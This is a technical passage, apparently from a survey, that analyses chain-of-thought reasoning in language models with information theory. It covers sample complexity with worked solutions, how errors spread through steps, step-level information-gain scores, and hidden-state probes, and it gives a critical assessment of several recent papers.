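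The damage from shuffling also depends on the size of the pieces being shuffled. He et al. found that shuffling tokens, which can be fragments of words, was as harmful as erasing the trace. The type of question matters too. Relevant words in any order may be enough to favour one option on a multiple-choice question, while a calculation depends on which number belongs to which quantity.

### What worked solutions reveal about a rule

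In the cases so far, the model has had to produce its own intermediate steps from what it learned elsewhere. Training examples can also include the steps, and these steps can carry Shannon information about the rule that connects questions with answers.

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much such traces help. In its model, a rule h turns each question into a trace and an answer. The learner has a set of candidate rules, one of which, h\*, produced the training examples. It discards every rule that disagrees with an example and picks any one of those that remain. Only the chosen rule's answers matter at test time, so a rule with the wrong steps and the right answers would be acceptable.

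For two rules, the CoT information is

I(h₁,h₂) = −log P[same steps and same answer]

where P is the probability over random questions and the logarithm is natural. If two rules always agree on everything, the value is 0, and no number of examples can distinguish them. If they never agree on both steps and answer, the value is infinite, and one example is enough.

For a set of rules and a target error ε, Altabaa and colleagues define I(ε) as the smallest value of I(h\*,h) among rules h whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions. It measures how easily traces distinguish the true rule from whichever of these rules is hardest to tell apart from it.

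Suppose each question gives two random digits, a and b. The true rule is to write their sum and answer "yes" if the sum is at least 17. A rival rule is to write their product and answer "yes" if the product is more than 80. The two rules give different answers for only 2 of the 100 possible questions, those with 8 and 9 in either order. The written numbers differ for 98 of the questions, all except those where both digits are 0 or both are 2.

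An example with only the answer therefore rules out the rival 2% of the time, while one with the written number rules it out 98% of the time. Each example provides −log 0.98 = 0.02 of information without steps and −log 0.02 = 3.91 with them. The learner needs 228 answer-only examples, or 2 worked solutions, to bring the rival's chance of surviving below 1%.

The general result follows from the same calculation. An unacceptable rule survives one example with probability at most exp(−I(ε)), so it survives m independent examples with probability at most exp(−m I(ε)). If there are |H| candidates, the probability that any unacceptable one survives is at most |H| times as large. This is no more than δ, the risk of failure that the learner accepts, if

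m ≥ (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With answers alone, the same argument has the target error ε in place of I(ε), because the only guarantee about an unacceptable rule is that its answer is wrong with probability more than ε. If the examples also contain steps, a mismatch in either the steps or the answer can rule it out, and I(ε) measures how often that happens. I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so under these assumptions traces can't increase the number of examples needed.

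Altabaa and colleagues also prove that no clever method can avoid this dependence. If the number of examples is below

log(1/δ) / I(ε)

then, with probability at least δ, some rule with an error of at least ε still fits all of them. This bound confirms the role of I(ε) but leaves out the number of rules. A second lower bound, based on Fano's inequality, includes the size of the set and allows for mistakes in the written steps. It uses an average of the CoT information between pairs of rules, while the upper bound uses the smallest value, so the two need not meet.

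The predictions were tested in simulations on two small sets of rules. The first consisted of finite automata that read strings of ten symbols and accept or reject them. The traces recorded the automaton's state after each symbol. The theory predicted that learning a perfect rule would take about 600 times fewer examples with traces, and the simulations showed an improvement of 100 to 1,000 times. Longer strings made each trace more informative because they ran through more of the automaton. Revealing more of a trace had diminishing returns, since the first few states already distinguished most of the rules.

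In the second set, a rule produced 16 bits one at a time, each depending on a weighted sum of the previous eight. The predicted improvement was only sixfold, and the measured improvement was about fivefold. The value of a worked solution therefore varies greatly between tasks, even when every step is correct. But these simulations searched through the rules directly and did not train neural networks.

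The guarantee that traces never hurt also requires the true rule to be among the candidates. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidate gives the right answers but none reproduces the traces. A learner that selects rules by how well they match the whole example learns nothing in this case, because every rule fails equally, and it would do better to ignore the steps. For such cases they define another version of the measure, which can be zero. Human solutions with skipped steps or inconsistent methods could cause a milder form of this problem.

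CoT information also can't explain why small models learned to solve mazes from training examples whose traces belonged to other mazes, because by this measure, steps that are independent of the rule for the answers give no advantage.

### How errors spread along a trace

Breaking a problem into familiar steps has a drawback, because a wrong intermediate answer changes the steps that follow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate this drawback from the benefit. They treat reasoning as a series of smaller questions. A "chain rule" forms each question from the original problem and the earlier questions and answers, and the model answers it.

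A model can work out 7 × 26 by computing 7 × 2, then 10 × 14, then 7 × 6, and finally 140 + 42. A model trained only on additions, products of single digits and multiplication by 10 could solve this problem without having seen a one-digit number multiplied by any two-digit number other than 10.

Suppose the model makes one mistake and writes 7 × 6 = 48. Its last question becomes 140 + 48 instead of 140 + 42. It correctly answers 188, and it would have answered 140 + 42 correctly too, so the error of 6 in the final answer comes entirely from reaching the wrong question.

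Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error of reasoning is at most the sum of two parts:

- The oracle-trajectory risk is the model's error on the last question when all earlier answers were correct.
- The trajectory-mismatch risk is the difference between the model's answer to that question and its answer to the last question it actually reached.

The first part is small if the last questions resemble the training data, even when the original problems do not. This extends the point about locality from facts to procedures, since in both cases the trace replaces an unfamiliar inference with familiar ones. "Benefit" is a loose name for the first part because it covers only the final step. The second part accounts for mistakes on the earlier steps.

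The second part can be as large as the scale of the loss allows, even if the model's answer to every possible question is very close to the truth and its final step is perfect. For example, if the next question depends on whether a result is above or below zero, an error of one millionth can lead to the wrong question and make the rest of the solution wrong. To rule this out, small changes must have limited effects in three places: the loss, the model's answers and the chain rule.

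When these conditions hold, two numbers determine how errors grow. Let φ be the most by which the model can magnify a difference between two questions when it answers them. Let δ now stand for the most by which the chain rule can magnify differences in the earlier text when it forms the next question. With K steps, the bound on the mismatch is proportional to the model's largest error on any question and to an amplification factor. In the simplest case, where φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, this factor is

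1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

For 11 steps, the factor is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, exactly 10 if φδ is 1, and about 113 if φδ is 1.5. As the number of steps increases, the error stays bounded in the first case, grows linearly in the second, and grows exponentially in the third.

The product φδ is not always a reliable guide. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, it is only 0.75, yet the factor for 11 steps is about 45. This happens because the chain rule can form a new question from an earlier one without using the model's answer to it. An error passed on this way grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step because the model doesn't damp it.

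Zhang and colleagues construct examples that reach this bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. Their description of the results as a precise theory of when reasoning helps and when it hurts goes somewhat too far, because an upper limit on the error of reasoning doesn't establish that a particular model would do better by answering directly. We would also need to know the model's error when it answers directly and how close its reasoning error comes to the limit. Nobody has measured φ or δ for a language model reasoning in words, where even the distance between two questions is hard to define.

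The theory also assumes a fixed number of steps, no random sampling and a chain rule that is available in advance. A real model must learn how to divide up a problem as well as how to answer the parts, and it may go back and correct a mistake. Errors have a gentler effect in the copying chain, where they move the prediction towards an even guess. Each imperfect link keeps 87.5% of the true dependence, so after ten links the chained estimate keeps about 26% of it.

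### Learning to do without the written steps

If traces help during training by revealing the rule, a model may no longer need to write them once it has learned it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen for a harder version of the parity problem. The question contains n bits, but the answer is the parity of only k of them, and the model must discover which ones.

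Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can fail badly on this problem if the examples contain only answers. A guess that gets 15 of 16 relevant bits right predicts the answer no better than a random one, so being close does not lower the loss. Huang and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that gradient-based training with limited precision cannot do meaningfully better than chance when the numbers of examples and updates are polynomial in n.

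Answers alone provide enough information to learn parity. If 16 of 30 bits matter, there are about 145 million possible selections. Any two selections give different answers to half of all questions, so each answer rules out about half of the wrong ones. By the argument of Altabaa and colleagues, 34 examples would identify the right selection with 99% probability if the learner could check all 145 million. CoT information measures how many examples a learner needs if it can search freely, but for parity, traces help because they make the search easy enough for gradient descent.

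The traces combine the 16 relevant bits in pairs, like a tournament. Eight steps each record the parity of one pair, four steps combine these results, two combine those, and the last gives the answer. To learn one of the first eight steps, the model only has to find two bits among 30. There are 435 possible pairs. The parity of the right pair always matches the value written in the trace, while the parity of a wrong pair matches half the time, so with the traces, the training signal distinguishes the right bits from the others.

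Huang and colleagues then remove the written steps one level at a time. In the first stage, the model sees the whole trace and its first layer learns to combine the pairs. In the second stage, blanks replace the eight values from the first round. The first layer already computes those values, so the second layer can learn the next round from the first layer's hidden vectors. After log₂ k stages, the model answers in one forward pass, with an error that becomes extremely small as n grows. The number of training examples stays polynomial in n.

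Researchers trained a four-layer transformer in four stages on inputs of 30 bits, 16 of them relevant. The loss jumped each time they removed a level of written steps, then quickly returned to almost zero. By the end, the model answered every validation question correctly without writing any steps, and each layer attended mainly to the two values it had to combine.

Huang and colleagues give the network considerable help. They train only its attention weights, and in the theoretical version they round these to whole numbers after each update. They specify in advance the function that computes the parity of two bits and which layer works on which level of the tournament. They also prevent each step from attending to others at its own level or above. The proof therefore shows that such learning is possible, but not that an ordinary transformer would find the same solution. Huang and colleagues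 note that tasks without such a clear structure would need some other way to decide which steps to remove first.

The emptied positions also stay in the text, and the model uses them to compute the pairs in parallel, much as the small transformers of Pfau and colleagues used rows of dots. Those models, too, learned to use filler only when some of their training examples contained suitable written steps. In both cases, the models needed the content of the traces during training but not afterwards.

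Early in training, the intermediate values written in a trace make the answer predictable to the network. Once the network's layers compute those values without the trace, the same text adds no usable information. Measuring how much reasoning helps a finished model can therefore miss much of what traces contributed during training, when they may have been indispensable.

Depth still limits how much a model can absorb in this way. The construction needs one layer for each round of the tournament, so 16 relevant bits require 4 layers and 1,024 require 10. Parity has solutions of fixed depth, even if this method doesn't find them. Tracking the rearrangements of five cups probably has no such solution, and if so, no training schedule could remove the need for written steps on long lists.

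## Measuring how much each written step tells about the answer

Finding where a solution goes wrong requires scoring its individual steps. People can label each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive for long solutions. Ton and colleagues (ICML 2025) propose a score that needs only the question, the reasoning trace and the correct answer. They assume that a correct step makes the correct answer easier to predict, while a wrong or irrelevant one does not.

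### Tasks a model has not learned

Ton and colleagues describe a problem as a state and a task. If the problem is to find z = 2(u + v) with u = 12 and v = 13, the first state contains the two given values. Adding them produces a state that also contains 25, and doubling 25 produces one that also contains 50. Addition and doubling are primitive tasks here, meaning basic operations that combine to form other tasks. The span of a set of operations is everything one can do by applying them in sequence.

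A task is unidentifiable for a model if no combination of the operations in its training data can perform it. A model that has learned only addition and doubling can compute 2(u + v), but taking a square root is unidentifiable for it. Whether a task is unidentifiable may also depend on the numbers involved, since a model might add two-digit numbers correctly and fail on ten-digit ones.

Two assumptions connect this idea with information. The first is that once two lines of reasoning separate at a step that the operations of one line cannot produce, the results on one line add no information about the results on the other beyond what their last shared state contains. The second is that a model always carries out some task within the span of its training, even when the problem requires something else, so it leaves the correct path at an unidentifiable step.

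Let S_j be all the text from the question to the end of step j. If step k is the first unidentifiable one, Theorem 3.3 of the paper gives

I(A;S_j|S_{j−1}) = 0 for every j ≥ k

Ton and colleagues call this conditional mutual information the information gain of step j. A positive gain at step k or later would mean the model was able to perform step k after all. They treat a detour differently if the model can abandon it using skills it already has. The detour should have little or no gain, but the gains should resume once the model returns to the right path.

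### The supervisor model

To estimate the gain, Ton and colleagues train a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from unfinished traces. One of their questions gives x = 51,290 and y = 90,718 and asks for 3x, 2y and their sum, 335,306. A three-step trace provides four training examples, with the question followed by zero, one, two or three steps. Each example ends with a separator and the correct answer, so the supervisor learns to answer immediately after the separator.

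If g is the probability that the supervisor gives to the correct answer, the gain of a step in one trace is

gain_j = log g(A|S_j) − log g(A|S_{j−1})

The average over many traces estimates the information gain. The average over all steps of one kind, such as multiplications, indicates how well the model performs that operation, but someone must first sort the steps by kind.

In practice, Ton and colleagues also divide the gain by the number of tokens in the answer. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.67 per token on a four-token answer makes the whole answer about 15 times as probable. In the arithmetic example, the target text repeats "3x + 2y =" before the number. The supervisor can easily predict these tokens, so they add almost nothing to the total gain but lower the average. Gains from experiments with different answer formats are therefore not comparable.

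They compare the method with an outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd. An outcome reward model is a classifier that reads an unfinished trace and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Math-Shepherd has a model complete the solution several times from the same point and counts how many completions reach the correct answer. With either method, a sharp drop in the score after a step suggests that the step is wrong.

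### Tests with known errors

The first test applied five operations, such as swapping neighbours or computing running totals, to lists of five numbers. Ton and colleagues simulated five models, each of which sometimes garbled one operation. Four garbled theirs at random half the time. The fifth garbled the third operation exactly when a certain number in the list exceeded 150 after the second operation. In traces with wrong answers, the gain stayed positive until the garbled step and then fell below zero.

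Both of the other methods gave misleading results for the model with the predictable error. The outcome reward model could already predict after the second step that the answer would be wrong, so its score dropped one step too early. Math-Shepherd used the faulty model to complete the solutions, so every completion failed, whichever step it started from. The supervisor avoided this problem because it predicts the correct answer rather than the model's success. The table gives this model's results for individual steps.

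| Method | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.96 | 98% | 6% |
| Outcome reward model | 0.77 | 98% | 54% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

Math-Shepherd's accuracy of 0.60 involves no skill. It flagged every step, and 60% of the steps were wrong.

In the second test, Llama-3-8B calculated 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for numbers below 100,000. It got 3x right 80% of the time, 2y 98% and the total 42%, with average gains of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027 respectively. Ton and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly at the third step. This is broadly right, but 3x was wrong in 20% of cases, and only 1.2% of traces had a correct answer despite a wrong intermediate result. This means about a third of the wrong totals must have followed an earlier error. In the example above, the model wrote 153,770 for 3x instead of 153,870, then correctly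 added the two numbers it had written.

The small gain at the last step is also ambiguous, because once both products are in the text, even a correct total gives little new information to a supervisor that can add. On individual steps, information gain had an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.51 for the outcome reward model and 0.53 for Math-Shepherd. Information gain flagged only 2% of the correct steps but missed about half of the wrong ones.

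The third test used word problems from GSM8K. Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions and then corrupt every multiplication, for example by writing 12 × 2 = 46. They filtered the data so that every wrong solution contained both a multiplication and a subtraction, and correct solutions contained neither. A method that uses only outcomes therefore can't identify which of the two operations caused the errors.

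| Average score | Addition | Corrupted multiplication | Division | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.99 | 0.026 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0.38 | 0.013 |

On average, information gain marked only multiplication as wrong. It was much less reliable on individual steps, where it marked 62% of the correct ones as wrong. Its accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the outcome reward model, which marked every step as wrong.

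The high gain for subtraction also conflicts with Theorem 3.3, which predicts no gain after the first unidentifiable step. In all three corrupted solutions the paper prints, the subtraction comes after a wrong multiplication. One miscalculates the capacity of 40 two-person chairs as 134 and then subtracts 16 empty chairs from 40. The result, 24 occupied chairs, is correct and useful because it doesn't depend on the wrong product. The theorem treats a solution as a single chain of steps, but an error in a real solution often affects only some of the later steps.

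### Solutions with human labels

Ton and colleagues checked their scores against natural errors using PRM800K, a dataset in which a version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems and people labeled each step. The neutral label covers steps that are ambiguous or contribute nothing.

| Human label | Average information gain | Average score of the outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.168 | 0.744 |
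| Neutral | −0.011 | 0.745 |
| Wrong | 0.058 | 0.734 |

Correct steps had the highest gain, while the outcome reward model hardly distinguished between correct, neutral and wrong steps. The theory predicts no gain from wrong steps, but their average gain was positive and higher than that of neutral steps. The supervisor was GPT-2, a much weaker model than the one that wrote the solutions. It could hardly have solved these problems itself, so some of the gain may come from numbers in the text that resemble the answer.

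On equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, information gain had an accuracy of 0.74 and the outcome reward model 0.69. Information gain flagged 84% of the wrong steps, while the outcome reward model flagged 55%. But information gain also flagged 37% of the correct steps, compared with 18% for the outcome reward model, so using it to discard wrong steps would remove about twice as many correct ones.

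Each pair of rates depends on the chosen threshold. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors, so these rates don't show which method is better at the same false-alarm rate. Ton and colleagues picked the best threshold for each method on separate data, which requires some labelled steps. Their classification results therefore depend partly on human annotation, although the information gains don't.

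### Information for a particular supervisor

Some of the average gains are negative, but true conditional mutual information can't be. A more basic difficulty is that the question in each of these problems determines the answer, and every S_j contains the question. By the data processing argument, the true information gain is therefore zero for every step, whether right or wrong. Theorem 3.3 is correct but can't help locate an error, because the same equation holds before the model makes one.

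The problem remains even if S_j leaves out the question, as long as the model computes each state from the previous one. Each new state then adds no information about the answer beyond what the previous state contains.

The paper's appendices do not resolve this objection. In every experiment, the supervisor's input begins with the question, and the proof of the gain formula relies on each state containing everything in the previous one. In another appendix, the paper predicts that a detour's gain will be "zero or negative", but an average gain cannot be negative under the paper's definition.

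The method works because the supervisor model is limited. The method estimates usable information, or V-information, where V is roughly the set of predictors that finetuning GPT-2 or Llama-3-8B can produce. Computation can increase this kind of information, as Anwar and colleagues also note, so a positive gain is possible. The estimate is approximate because V-information uses the best predictor for each kind of input, while Ton and colleagues train one network on traces of every length. If that network handles some lengths badly, even an average gain can be negative.

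The score therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the step. Every step would have a gain of about zero if the supervisor could solve the whole problem from the question alone, or if it were too weak to use any of the steps. Between these extremes, the gain can distinguish good steps from bad ones, but no theorem guarantees that correct steps have positive usable information or that wrong steps have none.

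### A necessary step with no gain

A simple counterexample is a question that gives four random bits and asks for their parity, A = x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ XOR x₄. As in the earlier three-bit example, the reader can use at most two symbols of the text. The model first writes z₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, then z₂ = x₃ XOR x₄, and finally the answer.

| Text available to the reader | Uncertainty about A | Gain of the latest step |
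|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 bit | |
| Question and z₁ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Question, z₁ and z₂ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Question, z₁, z₂ and the answer | 0 bits | 0 bits |

After the first step, the reader would still need three symbols: z₁, x₃ and x₄. The first step therefore has a gain of 0 bits, even though it is correct and the second step would be useless to this reader without it. The second step receives all the credit. If the model wrote z₂ first, z₁ would receive the credit instead, although the steps themselves would be the same.

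A rule that flags steps with no gain would mark two of these three correct steps as errors, although the total of 1 bit is still right. Averaging each step's gain over both orders would give z₁ and z₂ half a bit each, but this works only when the steps don't depend on each other.

A language model is less rigid than this reader, so z₁ might make the answer slightly easier to predict. The same difficulty can still arise whenever a solution combines several results at the end.

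### Wrong steps with a positive gain

A wrong step can also be informative. If the second step in the parity example is always wrong, a supervisor can learn to invert it, as in the three-bit case, so the step still has a gain of 1 bit.

Errors in real calculations are rarely so systematic, but a wrong number may share most of its digits with the right one. In the arithmetic example, the model wrote 335,206 instead of 335,306. Suppose the supervisor at first assigns equal probability to all ten values for each of the six digits, so its loss is 19.9 bits, and has learned that each digit the model writes is correct 90% of the time. Given 335,206, its loss falls to 7.3 bits, with about 0.15 bits for each of the five correct digits and 6.5 bits for the wrong one.

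The wrong total therefore has a gain of 12.7 bits, compared with 19 bits for the correct total. A threshold between the two values would separate them, but a threshold of zero would not. Partly correct steps like this could explain some of the positive gain of wrong steps in PRM800K.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a related problem. It concerns models that write out their thoughts before judging whether a solution is correct, with training that rewards only the final verdict. The thoughts must contain information about the outcome if the verdicts are accurate and not obvious in advance. Whether they also contain information about individual steps depends on how closely the steps determine the outcome. The chain rule for mutual information gives

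information about the steps ≥ information about the outcome − H(outcome|steps)

If the thoughts carry 0.8 bits about the outcome and the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the thoughts carry at least 0.7 bits about the labels. If the labels leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty, this lower bound falls to zero. According to the paper, the connection should be close in mathematics and looser in tasks where the steps affect success only indirectly.

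### Earlier scores for written explanations

Measuring an explanation by the fall in a predictor's loss is older than the work of Ton and colleagues. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced pointwise V-information in 2022 to measure how much usable information a single example contains:

PVI(x→y) = log g[x](y) − log g′[∅](y)

Here g is a model trained to predict y from x, and g′ is a model trained to predict y without x. Averaging the value over many examples estimates V-information. The value for a single example can be negative.

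*REV* applies this idea to an entire explanation. Its baseline sentence already contains the label, so the explanation could add no Shannon information about the label. The score therefore also depends on the predictor being limited.

The label in *REV* may be a model's own answer, and the score then concerns O rather than A. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their explanations had similar average scores of 0.92 and 0.99. The explanations supported the models' answers about equally well, whether or not the answers were correct.

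*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) extended pointwise V-information to individual steps. It also uses the predicted answer as the target. Its formula conditions on the earlier steps but not on the question, so a step can carry information even in Shannon's sense, for example by repeating a fact from the question.

They checked whether every step of good reasoning adds information, using reasoning chains from the EntailmentBank dataset. For comparison, they inserted a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant sentence into such chains. The table gives the share of chains in which every group of consecutive steps had a positive total information gain.

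| Steps in each group | Original chains | Chains with a useless sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 35% to 39% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 69% to 73% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 81% to 83% |

More than a quarter of the original chains thus contained at least one step without a positive gain. This would happen if some steps prepare for later ones, as in the parity example, but the predictor's mistakes could also be the cause. Grouping the steps mostly removes the problem, but it also makes the useless sentences harder to detect. The difference between the two kinds of chain shrinks from at least 34 percentage points to about 10.

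Prasad and colleagues score a step's correctness separately from its information gain. They use another model to check that each conclusion follows from its premises and doesn't contradict anything earlier. To test both scores, they generated 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem with a T5 model and selected the one with the best score. Accuracy was 18.7% when they selected by information gain, 19.6% by correctness and 20.5% by both, compared with 17.3% for a single solution generated by always choosing the most probable token. The improvements are small, but they suggest that the two scores measure different things.

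*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between two explanations of the same step. One comes from asking a stronger model about that step, and the other comes from a complete solution. The score measures which explanation helps a student model more under identical conditions, with the student's weights fixed. This avoids comparing early steps with late ones, but it does not measure how much the step itself matters.

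### Entropy over the possible answers

*Think or Not?* (2025) takes the probabilities from the reasoning model itself instead of using a supervisor. After each step, the researchers interrupt the trace and add a phrase such as "The correct answer is". For a multiple-choice question, the next-token probabilities then show how likely the model is to choose each option. For an open question, the researchers extend the most probable continuations into complete answers and keep the most likely ones as candidates.

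The first score is the fall in entropy over these candidates. It measures how much more certain the model becomes of its own answer, so a confident mistake counts as progress. The second is a targeted score based on the probability of the correct answer, like the gain of Ton and colleagues. Its printed formula is the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one, so a helpful step has a negative value. Comparing this score with the others requires reversing its sign.

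When QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, reached the correct answer, entropy usually fell along the trace and the probability of that answer rose. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers, entropy first rose and then fell. A rule that rejects every step that raises entropy would have removed parts of successful reasoning. Traces that ended correctly also had lower entropy before the model wrote anything, so some of the link between low entropy and correctness comes from easier questions rather than better steps.

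*Think or Not?* also reports that longer traces diverge more from the ideal solution, but this result is less convincing. The researchers define their measure, InfoBias, as negative mutual information, then replace mutual information with another measure of statistical dependence and divide it by the number of tokens. If the dependence stays the same, a longer trace has a higher InfoBias, so this division could explain part of the reported trend.

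The researchers use entropy to decide when the model should stop reasoning. They average −p log₂ p over the candidate answers and stop once the average falls below a fraction α of the maximum value of −p log₂ p, which is 0.53 bits. With four candidates and α = 0.1, the model can stop when it gives one answer a probability of about 97.5% and divides the rest equally among the other three. The table compares this rule with full reasoning.

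| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early stopping | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 97.00% | 97.73% | 1,132 | 380 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 70.67% | 71.33% | 14,596 | 4,634 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, GSM8K | 95.09% | 95.98% | 719 | 356 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, AIME 2025 | 56.67% | 57.33% | 9,528 | 4,765 |

The saving in tokens is large, but the evidence for better accuracy is weak. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and each model attempted them five times, so each improvement there is just one more correct answer out of 150. The DeepSeek model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, became slightly less accurate on two other benchmarks.

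As the researchers raised α, so that QwQ-32B stopped reasoning at a higher entropy, its accuracy on ProntoQA dropped from almost 100% to about 72%. On MMLU-Pro, it dropped by 17 percentage points, to 60%. Accuracy hardly changed on CommonsenseQA, whose questions require little reasoning. At the same level of remaining uncertainty, a model can therefore have reasoned enough for one kind of problem but not for another.

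## What the model's hidden states reveal about the answer during reasoning

Scores for written steps use only the text of a trace and the model's output probabilities. With an open model, researchers can also examine the hidden vectors at each token. These vectors may carry information about the answer before the model writes it.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
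| Dependence estimator | Calculate how closely hidden vectors vary with the correct answer | Correlation |
| Probe | Train a small predictor to read the answer from hidden vectors | Correlation that this kind of predictor can use |
| Patching | Copy a hidden vector from one run into another | A causal effect on what the model writes next |
| Steering | Shift a hidden vector in a chosen direction | A causal effect of that direction |

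The data processing inequality also applies to hidden vectors, so any gain during reasoning is a gain in usable information. The fall in a probe's loss estimates V-information, where V is the set of probes of that type.

### Peaks during reasoning

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* tests five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and QwQ-32B on 100 problems from MATH. At each generated token, it compares the last layer's vector with a vector obtained by feeding the reference answer into the same model. Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors of thousands of numbers, so the paper uses a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

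HSIC asks whether observations that are similar in one variable are also similar in the other. The similarity of two vectors at distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. With n paired observations, the estimate is

HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

K_X and K_Y are tables of the similarities within each variable, H subtracts their averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product.

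Values were low and stable at most steps but rose sharply at a few. The paper defines a peak as a step whose value exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. The distilled Qwen-7B averaged 2.6 peaks per trace, or 0.51% of its steps, and the distilled Llama-8B averaged 24.5, or 4.8%. In a normal distribution, about 0.35% of values would pass this threshold, so the Qwen-7B figure is not very remarkable. Traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests they were cut off at 512, so the study may have covered only the beginning of many solutions.

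The researchers converted each peak vector into the token it made most probable. Frequent tokens included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore", which the paper calls thinking tokens. But the most frequent tokens for QwQ-32B included "To", "the" and "we", which may rank high just because they are common words.

The peaks were less pronounced in the original models than in their distilled versions. A measure of how far the peaks stood out rose from 3.36 to 4.52 after reasoning training for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 2.55 to 2.60 for Qwen2.5-32B.

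### What the estimator can establish

Dependence between high-dimensional hidden vectors and answers is easy to find but hard to interpret. Suppose 100 problems have 100 different answers, and each problem produces a different hidden vector. Simply counting which vectors occur with which answers would give an estimate of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information about the answer, even if the vector encoded only the length of the question. Avoiding this error requires an assumption about which vectors count as similar.

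In HSIC, σ sets that assumption, and the researchers chose its value by searching between 50 and 400. HSIC is not measured in bits. Doubling every number in the vectors leaves mutual information unchanged but changes HSIC, as halving σ would. A high value could also reflect subject matter or notation that the problem and answer share, as geometry problems and their answers tend to.

The reported values also don't match the printed formula, which can't exceed 1 with this similarity function. The average for the distilled Qwen-32B is 4.04, so the calculation must have included some other scaling. The paper plots a separate curve for each problem, but each step of one problem has only one hidden vector, and the paper doesn't explain what the n observations are. If they are the individual numbers in the two vectors, HSIC measures how alike the vectors are, rather than how the hidden state changes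 when the answer changes.

A last-layer vector mainly serves to predict the next token, so at a peak labelled "Wait", the model is about to write "Wait". The vector there may resemble the answer's vector because both occur where a new sentence could begin, even if the model isn't computing the answer there.

The paper's theorems don't settle the matter. One of them limits the probability of error to

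error ≤ ½ H(A|h₁, …, h_T)

where h₁ to h_T are the hidden vectors and entropy is in bits. This holds for the best guess anyone could make from the vectors, and the model's output O may be worse. The bound also depends on what the vectors reveal together, whereas the peaks measure each vector separately.

### Do the words at the peaks matter?

To test whether the thinking tokens affect accuracy, the researchers set their probabilities to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell considerably, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. Accuracy fell unevenly, partly because a model that could not write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead.

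This experiment shows that the models need some of the banned words, but it doesn't show that they need the peaks. Words chosen at random from a large vocabulary are mostly ones that a mathematical solution would rarely use, whereas the thinking tokens included "So", "Let", "If", "Then" and "To", which are hard to avoid.

Studies that targeted hesitation words more narrowly found much less harm. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but" and a few similar words less probable. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same, and responses became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocked words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and reported better efficiency with acceptable performance.

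*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics* also proposes two uses for the peaks. The first passes the hidden vector through the same layer twice whenever the model writes a thinking token. This raised the distilled Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by a relative 20%, which would take a model from 15 correct answers out of 30 to 18. The second appends a thinking token to a finished response so that the model continues. On GSM8K, accuracy kept rising beyond 1,024 tokens, where the unmodified model levelled off. On AIME 2024, the method overtook the unmodified model only above 6,144 tokens. Neither result shows that the peaks themselves matter, because extra processing or text elsewhere might also have helped.

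If words such as "Wait" mark important computation, the model's expected answer should change around them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes with probes that predict the model's final choice on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift in the probe's prediction as otherwise. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In GPT-OSS 120B, reconsiderations and similar steps tended to come before the shifts. The results changed considerably with the researchers' choice of window and threshold.

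The connection was clearer for whole responses. In responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on MMLU were reconsiderations, realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. Such steps are therefore a sign of uncertainty somewhere in the response, but they don't reliably show where it is resolved.

### How far ahead a probe can read

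Boppana and colleagues' probes could predict the model's final choice on MMLU with high accuracy from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. Only probes that pooled vectors from the whole trace up to that point worked. Linear probes that read a single token's vector stayed near chance, so a probe may fail because of which vectors it reads, even when the hidden states contain information about the answer.

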